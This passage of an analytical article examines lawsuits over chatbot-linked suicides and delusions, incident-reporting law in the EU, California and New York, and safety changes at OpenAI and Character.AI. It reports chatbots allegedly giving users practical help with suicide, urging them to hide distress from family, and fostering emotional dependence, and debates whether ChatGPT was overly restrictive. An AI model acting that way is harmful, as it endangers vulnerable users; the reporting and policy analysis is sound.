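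Under a traditional rule, a deliberate suicide is an independent act, or "intervening cause", that breaks the link between another person's carelessness and the death. But courts may hold a defendant responsible if it had a duty to protect the person, as a hospital does, or if its conduct produced the state of mind that led to the suicide.

A California precedent could help OpenAI. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the state's supreme court ruled that church counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. OpenAI could argue that a general chatbot has no greater duty than a pastor. The families' best reply would be that they allege more than missing referrals. They say ChatGPT also gave people practical help with suicide and discouraged them from telling their relatives, and a duty not to make things worse is easier to establish than a duty to rescue.

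In four of the first eight coordinated cases, the families also allege that OpenAI broke the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If a company breaks a safety law, a court may treat the breach as negligence. The argument also helps the families show causation, because suicide is what that law is meant to prevent. But they would have to explain how the help was deliberate, since the law doesn't recognise a chatbot as having intentions and nobody at OpenAI was reading the conversations as they happened.

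A company also has a weak claim that a suicide broke the chain of causation if it could foresee the suicide. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and in October it estimated how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. Both statements are useful evidence in a suit over a later death, such as Austin Gordon's or Mathias Habib's, but are less useful to Adam Raine's parents, who need evidence of what the company knew before April 2025.

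California juries ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which it can be even if there were other causes. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore wouldn't defeat his parents' claim by themselves. But conduct usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The families will need expert witnesses on that question, and their lawyers expect both sides to challenge each other's experts under Sargon, a precedent that lets California judges exclude speculative opinions. Because there is so little research on how chatbots affect people in crisis, those challenges could decide some cases before a jury hears them.

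### Is misuse a defence?

OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit blames Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, but prefaces this with "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, so the phrase doesn't concede that ChatGPT played a part.

A manufacturer is least likely to be liable for misuse that nobody could have predicted. A car maker, however, has to expect that people will speed. OpenAI says Adam's use was "unforeseeable", but its own terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which suggests that it did foresee such use.

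A weaker version of the defence, that Adam was partly at fault, is more plausible. California juries can divide fault between the parties and reduce damages accordingly. A jury that assigned 30% of the fault to Adam and 70% to OpenAI would have accepted part of OpenAI's argument and still found that the company contributed to his death. Headlines about the size of an award might therefore leave out how the jury divided the fault, which is the most important part of the verdict.

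### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The families' lawyers expect OpenAI to raise the First Amendment early in the coordinated cases. Conway's reluctance to call chatbot output speech doesn't bind a California court, and she hadn't heard any evidence when she wrote.

The families' strongest evidence is what ChatGPT wrote, but a claim based on its words invites the free speech defence. Their lawyers therefore focus on features such as ChatGPT's memory, its human-like manner and its tendency to flatter. It will be hard for a judge to separate those features from the words. If ChatGPT tells a boy to keep something from his mother, for example, lawyers can dispute whether that is a dangerous design or an opinion.

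Even if chatbot output counts as speech, the company wouldn't automatically win. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence. But Carter knew what she was doing, and a judge might find that difference decisive.

AI companies could also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. According to National Law Review, this is highly unlikely to work because plaintiffs now attack design features. A simpler objection is that ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, not another user. If a judge accepted either the speech defence or the Section 230 defence, the families could lose without anyone examining what happened to their relatives, so a defeat on those grounds would not show whether chatbots are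 safe.

### What have governments done?

According to Rinkerman (2026), Florida was the first US state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation. The Canadian province of British Columbia filed its own suit in September 2026.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The lawsuits are better understood as one set of allegations in eight courts than as eight investigations that reached the same conclusion.

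The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. They rely mostly on consumer protection law, so they could win by proving that the company misled people, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, reports that they also allege a public nuisance, meaning a danger to residents' health in general. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it meets certain conditions, a demand largely unrelated to teenage suicide.

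OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That figure may well be accurate, but an average can't show much about the few who use it most. Adam Raine's parents say he was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

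Oregon followed on 17 November with a suit for at least $2.035 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The state based that figure on the number of children in Oregon who use ChatGPT or could, not on measured harm. Its lawyers rely partly on the deaths of Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin, which also appear in private suits.

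Oregon also cites a newer test by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which gave ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18, more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25% of cases, the chatbot offered no helpline, professional or other medical resource. If the test was fair, that is a poor result for a product meant for teenagers, more than a year after the Raines sued. The test covered only the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show what happened to any child who received one.

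In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could be more informative than another complaint, because companies have to supply information that families can't get, but the inquiry is not a finding of harm.

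Lawmakers have also given families new grounds to sue. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl they call Emma sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that they are suing partly under a California law on companion chatbots that took effect this year. They allege that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress, though she never made an attempt. Google responded that it shows helpline information in search and has built the same protections into its AI search features. A court may have to decide whether the law covers a general chatbot like Gemini.

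The states have reason to be optimistic, because similar claims against social media companies have recently led to verdicts and a settlement. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that verdicts in New Mexico and California state courts in March held social media companies liable for harm to minors. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. These results show that a technology company can lose a case about design, but they aren't evidence about chatbots, which the juries didn't have to consider.

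### What can the number of lawsuits show?

The number of coordinated cases rose from 12 to 33 in ten months. Publicity alone can bring in new suits, so the increase doesn't mean harm nearly tripled. In November 2025, the two firms behind most of the early cases, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, were already investigating dozens of other possible clients.

Not all 33 cases involve a death. Three of the first eight, including Brooks's, concern the plaintiffs' own injuries. In one of the newer suits, Hindustan Times reports, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her but dropped the case for lack of evidence. OpenAI also faces suits over shootings.

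Lawyers have good reason to prefer cases with a sympathetic victim, a complete transcript and a few shocking replies, because these are easier to win. They have less reason to represent someone who deleted his chats, even if a chatbot did him great harm, or someone whose chatbot merely failed to detect that she was getting worse. The lawsuits that reach court therefore probably make the typical harmful conversation seem more extreme than it is, and leave out many of the less dramatic ones.

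The lawyers also had to present the cases as similar, because a court coordinates suits only if they share important questions. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, warns that the lawyers' motion is "a partisan presentation". The motion lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in all eight cases, including Adam Raine's, although the published excerpts of his chats are about despair, not delusion. The motion also gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another.

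According to the same motion, all eight cases involve GPT-4o and harm from April 2025 onwards. This might mean that something went wrong with that model, and the experiments on GPT-4o make that plausible. But Tech Justice Law had helped prepare all eight suits, including the Raines' original complaint, and a firm building a case against one model will naturally look for more clients who used it.

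The most valuable evidence may come from discovery, when each side has to hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to question at least 20 people from OpenAI. Unlike chat logs, internal emails and test results could show what the company knew about these risks and when. If OpenAI settles first, as Character.AI did, the public may never see these documents.

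## Do these cases count as serious incidents under the rules for reporting them?

A suicide to which a chatbot contributed would be a serious incident under the European Union's AI Act and under the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. But it would fall outside the incident-reporting laws of California and New York, which lawmakers wrote with catastrophes in mind.

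Two invented cases make the comparison easier. In the first, a woman talks to a general-purpose chatbot for months about wanting to die. It gives her practical help with suicide and discourages her from telling her family, and she takes her own life. In the second, a man becomes convinced over three weeks that a chatbot is a god, and doctors keep him in hospital for ten days. In both cases, the developer knows what happened, accepts that its chatbot contributed, and released the model recently enough for every rule to apply.

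| Text | Harm and causal link | Who must report, and from when | Suicide | Hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health | Developers of models with "systemic risk", from August 2025 | Serious | Probably serious |
| EU Code of Practice | As in the Act | Developers that sign the Code, from August 2025 | Serious | Probably serious |
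| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | As above | Providers of high-risk systems, originally from August 2026 | Normally no duty | Normally no duty |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a death or bodily injury caused by loss of control | Frontier developers, from January 2026 | Outside | Outside |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Frontier developers, from January 2027 | Outside | Outside |
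| OECD, incident | AI directly or indirectly leads to any harm to health | Nobody (published May 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, serious incident | AI directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health | Nobody | Yes | Probably |
| OECD, disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society | Nobody | No | No |

### The European Union

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes. The first, as quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines, is "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". The others concern critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment. A single death is enough, even if the person who died wasn't the user, so Soelberg's killing of his mother would count if ChatGPT contributed to it.

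The word "indirectly" matters because a suicide involves the person's own decision. According to *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft guidelines cover harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A company therefore couldn't avoid reporting a death just because the user had broken its terms of service.

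The man's ten-day hospital stay is less certain to count as a serious incident. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), points out that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague. Drug regulators treat a reaction as serious if it puts the patient in hospital, and the man's stay would qualify by that standard.

An incident can meet the definition without anyone having to report it. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority, but high-risk systems are those used for purposes such as hiring and medical devices, and don't normally include general chatbots. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the guidance on Article 73 was expected to start applying. The EU has since postponed many of its high-risk rules, so the date may have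 changed.

The duty in Article 55 is more likely to apply to ChatGPT. It requires developers of general-purpose models that present systemic risk to report any serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Freshfields. A companion app built on a smaller model might have no such duty.

Article 55's reporting duty seems to cover a single death, because it applies to serious incidents and the Act's definition of those includes one death. A developer could argue that the article concerns only large-scale harm, and that one suicide doesn't qualify. The Act's description of systemic risks, quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, gives some support to that argument, since it mentions major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and "serious consequences to public health and safety". The draft guidelines don't settle the matter, because they cover only Article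 73.

Developers can meet their obligations by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident. They must explain the chain of events and the model's part in it. They must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents.

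Most of the known deaths happened too early for the reporting rules to cover them. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 for newly released models, and the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Of the eight suicides with the most public detail, six happened before the duties began in August 2025. Austin Gordon died in November 2025, but he used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which were both on sale before the duties began. Mathias Habib died in April 2026 and may well have used a newer model, but he lived in Lebanon, and it is unclear whether a developer must tell the AI Office about a death outside the EU.

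### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
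- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

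Sixty suicides in a year would probably fall outside this definition, even if a lawyer could argue that they were a single incident because they all followed from one faulty update. The definition lists murder but not aiding a suicide, which California treats as a separate crime. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which may include some of what the chatbots told people.

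The best remaining argument for including the woman's death is that it resulted from a "loss of control", which the law doesn't define and for which it sets no minimum number of victims. If OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to help with suicide and it helps anyway, OpenAI has in one sense lost control of it. But that reading seems strained, because the legislature's findings mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks, which suggests a model acting on its own rather than one giving a customer bad answers. The man in hospital would be even harder to include, since a delusion isn't a bodily injury.

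The law applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, and a user's suicidal message isn't one, so developers have no duty under this rule to call for help when a user is about to kill himself.

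New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the state's RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate has the same four kinds of incident as California's law and the same threshold of more than 50 people. It sets a shorter deadline, as developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

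A developer could therefore truthfully report no critical safety incidents in a year when several of its users had died with its chatbot's help. The two laws are meant to warn governments about catastrophic risks, so this isn't necessarily a flaw in them. California has separate laws on companion chatbots.

### The OECD definitions

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which are not binding but are intended for use across countries. It defines an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. An incident that leads to a death or serious harm to health counts as serious, in line with the EU's definition.

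Perset and Aranda also answer two questions that the EU text leaves open. They count psychological harm as harm to health, so the man's delusions were clearly an incident and his hospital stay was probably a serious one. They also count harm from misuse, whether or not the user intended it. Under that definition, OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT would not affect whether his death was an AI incident, though it might matter a good deal in deciding who was to blame.

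A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope. One suicide doesn't do that, however terrible it is for the family. A series of events can count as one incident, so many deaths could in principle add up to a disaster, but only if they disrupted the community. The OECD calls an event a "hazard" when a chatbot nearly causes harm. If a friend had saved the woman before she came to any harm, her conversations would be a hazard.

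### What will California's chatbot laws count?

SB 243, which California's governor signed in October 2025, covers suicide more directly. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and its reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. Operators of companion chatbots must then tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. Under the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and the office must publish data from the reports.

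The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, rather than by how the company sells it. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT may well count as a companion chatbot, and the lawsuit over Gemini could test whether general-purpose chatbots do.

Operators don't have to count deaths, and often couldn't, since they may never learn that a user has died. The number of referrals is a poor substitute. If the law had applied during Adam Raine's lifetime, his case might have appeared in the published data only as the 100 or more referrals that OpenAI says he received, which would look like a safeguard working. A rise in total referrals could mean that more users were in crisis, that the chatbot had more users, or that it had become better at recognising distress.

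A newer California law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's public support. The law replaces SB 243's rules on minors. The yearly referral reports still seem to be required, because the California State Assembly listed them separately in its analysis of the bill.

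Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin that July. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators that admit children must give outsiders a way to report child safety incidents to them, and the state's attorney general must set up a public channel for complaints by 2028. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of chatbot conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the conversations for at least three years, which could preserve the best evidence. But the duties National Law Review lists don't include telling the state about the death and don't cover adults, who made up half of the eight suicides.

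### How do incident databases find cases?

Two public collections partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. Most are news articles, and editors group articles about the same event into one entry. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor links news articles to entries that an AI system has summarised and classified.

The monitor's entry on the Danish hospital study, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, illustrates how this can go wrong. It labels the study an incident because chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The researchers claimed only that patients' notes were compatible with harm, and they counted suicidal thoughts and self-harm, not suicides. The deaths probably came from lawsuits that the news articles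 also mentioned. The entry also combines 38 patients into one incident, so anyone counting entries would understate the number of people while accepting too strong a claim about the cause. (The OECD adds that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.)

The larger problem is the cases that never reach the news. For a suicide to appear in either database, someone usually has to find the chats, connect them with the death and talk to a reporter or a lawyer. Many news organisations also limit their coverage of suicide for fear of encouraging others. A hospital stay is even less likely to be reported, because doctors can't name their patients and a person who has recovered from a delusion may not want to talk about it publicly. The 28 patients in the Vanderbilt study are known only because researchers searched medical records.

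The Code of Practice's requirement to watch the news and incident databases has the same weakness. Developers could find many more cases by searching their own users' conversations, which outsiders can't do. But when a conversation stops, developers can't tell from it whether the user died, went to hospital or lost interest.

### Has any developer reported such a case?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has reported one of these cases as a serious incident. In Europe, developers send the reports to the AI Office. California exempts its reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with lawmakers may have trade secrets removed. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but neither would include a suicide like the woman's, because it falls outside the definition.

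A developer could announce that it had filed a report, but a developer being sued has a strong reason not to file one. Under the EU's definition, filing would suggest that the company accepts its system led to a death, at least indirectly, and the family's lawyers would quote the report in court. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, so by its account there would be nothing to report. Drug companies have less of this problem because they must report suspected reactions but don't have to concede that the drug caused them. A similar rule for chatbots would let a developer report a death and still contest the lawsuit.

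## What did developers do after the first warnings?

No rule required Character.AI or OpenAI to report the deaths linked to their chatbots, but both companies have changed their products repeatedly since 2024. Most of the changes came soon after a lawsuit or a wave of complaints. The companies may have been correcting faults as they found them, or they may have tolerated faults until somebody objected.

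### The early warnings

The first linked death became public in March 2023, when Pierre's widow spoke to La Libre. Chai Research then added its message about getting help. That August, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who later led the search of Danish psychiatric records, warned in an editorial in Schizophrenia Bulletin that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to them. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he was acting on a "gut feeling" after trying ChatGPT. He still says the link needs testing, although he is personally "quite certain" that it is causal.

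A gut feeling is weak evidence, but Østergaard was specific about who was at risk, and a developer could easily have told people with a history of psychosis to be careful. John Jacquez, a Californian with schizoaffective disorder who is suing OpenAI, told Harrison Dupré for *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds* that he saw no such warning and "never would've touched the program" if he had. That's easy to say in hindsight, but some people would surely have listened to a warning.

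### What did Character.AI change?

Character.AI announced its first changes on 23 October 2024, eight months after Sewell Setzer's death and soon after his mother sued. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes the changes, which included stricter filtering for minors and a pop-up with a crisis line when the software detected words about suicide or self-harm. According to Harrison Dupré, the company made a second set of promises less than a month later, after reports of chatbots on its platform with themes of suicide and paedophilia.

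In December 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s, built to prevent romantic or suggestive conversations. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes parental controls as part of the same release, but they were still in development according to *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* (Gülen, 2024).

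The largest change came a year later, on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company gave questions from regulators as one reason. Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms the November date. Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with Stories, a feature that lets them choose how a plot develops.

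This was a much stronger measure than the earlier ones, because it removed the conversations instead of filtering them. It also suggests that a year of filtering had not satisfied the company or its regulators. In October 2025, for example, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. (The reporter was an adult, so her test may not have involved the model for teenagers.)

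The ban depends on the company knowing who is under 18. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who represents several of the plaintiffs, called it a "good first step" but told Nolan that Character.AI had not explained how it would check ages. She also objected that adults would still have the features that foster emotional dependence, and warned that suddenly cutting off dependent children might hurt them.

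### Why did OpenAI bring GPT-4o back?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog. Many users were upset. The next day, in a post that Willison reproduced, Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would "watch usage" while deciding how long to offer it.

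Some customers had been cancelling their subscriptions, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025). Within about a week, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as a default for all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before removing it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

OpenAI had not presented the removal of GPT-4o as a safety measure in its release notes, so restoring the model did not openly reverse a safety decision. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their work to GPT-5 and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". That warmth probably did not harm most of them. But users who depended emotionally on GPT-4o had the strongest reason to ask for it back, and they may also have been the most likely to be harmed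 by it.

### What did OpenAI do after the Raines sued?

The Raines sued OpenAI in late August 2025. On 2 September, the company promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to introduce parental controls within a month. It introduced them in September, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI's ChatGPT will soon allow 'erotica' for adults in major policy shift*.

OpenAI also promised to pass sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By 28 September it was testing this. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post quoted by Willison that ChatGPT might switch models for a single message when the topic was sensitive or emotional, in response to "strong reactions" from GPT-4o users. OpenAI kept the switching anyway, and on 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress,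 according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

On 14 October Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes the full passage. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported that he expected to allow erotica for verified adults around December. At the end of January, OpenAI was still working on its version for adults.

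The new default model was 11 days old when Altman wrote this. Austin Gordon's last exchange with ChatGPT was about two weeks later.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the date and says that business customers could use the model in custom chatbots until 3 April and that programmers could still reach it through the API.

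In May, OpenAI added two safeguards to ChatGPT. The first, safety summaries, helps it recognise a risk that builds up over several conversations. The second, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), lets an adult name a friend or relative as an emergency contact. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message with no details of the chat.

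Zane Shamblin's final conversation lasted several hours, so an alert to an emergency contact might have reached someone in time. But he would have had to choose a contact beforehand, and that person would have had to accept. People who are hiding suicidal thoughts may not want to choose one, though some might do so while they are well.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

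Both parent and child must agree to link their accounts, but the main protections apply even if they haven't. OpenAI estimates ages from clues such as the kinds of questions a person asks, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, but it doesn't verify them. It had introduced this system in most markets by January 2026, three months before Mathias Habib's death, so his parents' lawsuit may show whether the system identified him as a minor and what difference that made.

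### How long did the responses take?

| Warning | Later change | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Østergaard's editorial, August 2023 | OpenAI announces standard tests for emergencies such as psychosis, October 2025 | 26 months |
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | Character.AI adds a crisis pop-up, October 2024 | 8 months |
| Megan Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | 13 months |
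| The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | ChatGPT gets parental controls, September 2025 | About 1 month |
| The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Nearly 6 months |
| Lawsuits over adults' deaths, by November 2025 | ChatGPT gets emergency contacts for adults, May 2026 | About 6 months |

The dates alone can't show that a warning caused the change that followed it. OpenAI wrote on 2 September 2025 that its work on distressed users was "already underway", and parental controls probably take longer than a week to design. Character.AI may not have known of its connection with Sewell's death until his mother's lawyers contacted it. Still, the longest gap followed the only warning in the table that came from a researcher rather than from a death or a lawsuit.

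### Have the changes worked?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published test results for the updated GPT-5. OpenAI used more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three areas, and software scored whether the replies met the company's standards. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's.

| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, August GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, October GPT-5 | Reduction in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
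|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad reply. The rise from 27% to 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI trained the new model on the same detailed guides to good and bad replies that it wrote and used for scoring. The August model was scored partly on rules it had never been taught.

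The clinicians' results are probably a better guide than the software's scores. The clinicians found 39% fewer bad replies about psychosis and similar problems, while in the software's scores the share of bad replies fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the software's scores were measured against the August GPT-5. The clinicians also worked with OpenAI, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

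OpenAI estimated that bad replies in actual use had fallen by 65% to 80%, but it didn't publish the rates behind that estimate. A 65% cut could take the rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. With 1.2 million people a week showing signs of suicidal planning, either tens of thousands or a few thousand could still be getting a bad reply each week.

Results from outside tests are more mixed. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o in *DelusionEval*, but ChatGPT for Teens did poorly in the Common Sense Media test that Oregon cited.

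Ortutay describes an earlier test, from 2025, in which researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them about risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans for it. The two tests of teenage use measured different things, so comparing them can't show how much ChatGPT improved. None of these tests measured whether fewer people came to harm.

### Did OpenAI come to tolerate the problem?

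Diane Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance suggests a test with three conditions: the company knew that its product fell short of its own standard, it kept the product in use, and its standard shifted to fit what the product did.

OpenAI has met the first condition since at least August 2025, when it wrote that ChatGPT's answers might break its rules on suicide after a long conversation. It also meets the second, because it kept selling ChatGPT. But almost any company that sells a product while repairing it would meet both, so most of the argument is about the third.

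The evidence that developers tolerated these problems comes mainly from GPT-4o. The clinicians' results imply that it gave bad replies to difficult messages between 1.6 and 2.1 times as often as the new default model. OpenAI published those results in October 2025 and left GPT-4o available to paying users for another 109 days. Bowen Wan allegedly received the plan for giving up her epilepsy medicine during that period. When OpenAI announced the model's retirement, it cited improvements in newer models and low use, but didn't mention safety. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users of October 2025, it is about 800,000 people.

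On this reading, OpenAI judged GPT-4o by a looser standard because customers liked it. Altman's October statement and the company's January promise of fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" would then be signs that this standard was slipping. NASA was reassured when shuttles came back safely. After the Raines sued, OpenAI could not point to a similar safety record, but it could take reassurance from its low estimates of how many users were in crisis.

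The same events also support a more favourable reading, in which OpenAI's written standards became stricter. In October 2025 it made its rules about delusions and indirect signs of suicide risk more explicit, and added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. In August 2026 it tightened its rules for teenagers. Unlike NASA, which came to accept the damage to its seals, OpenAI kept describing bad replies as failures and trained newer models to avoid them.

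OpenAI also kept switching models in sensitive conversations after GPT-4o's users complained, which suggests it cared about more than pleasing them. Leaving GPT-4o available for a while may have been kinder to people who depended on it, for the reason Jain gave about Character.AI's teenagers. A chatbot can also be less preachy with an adult who is well and remain just as careful with one who is suicidal.

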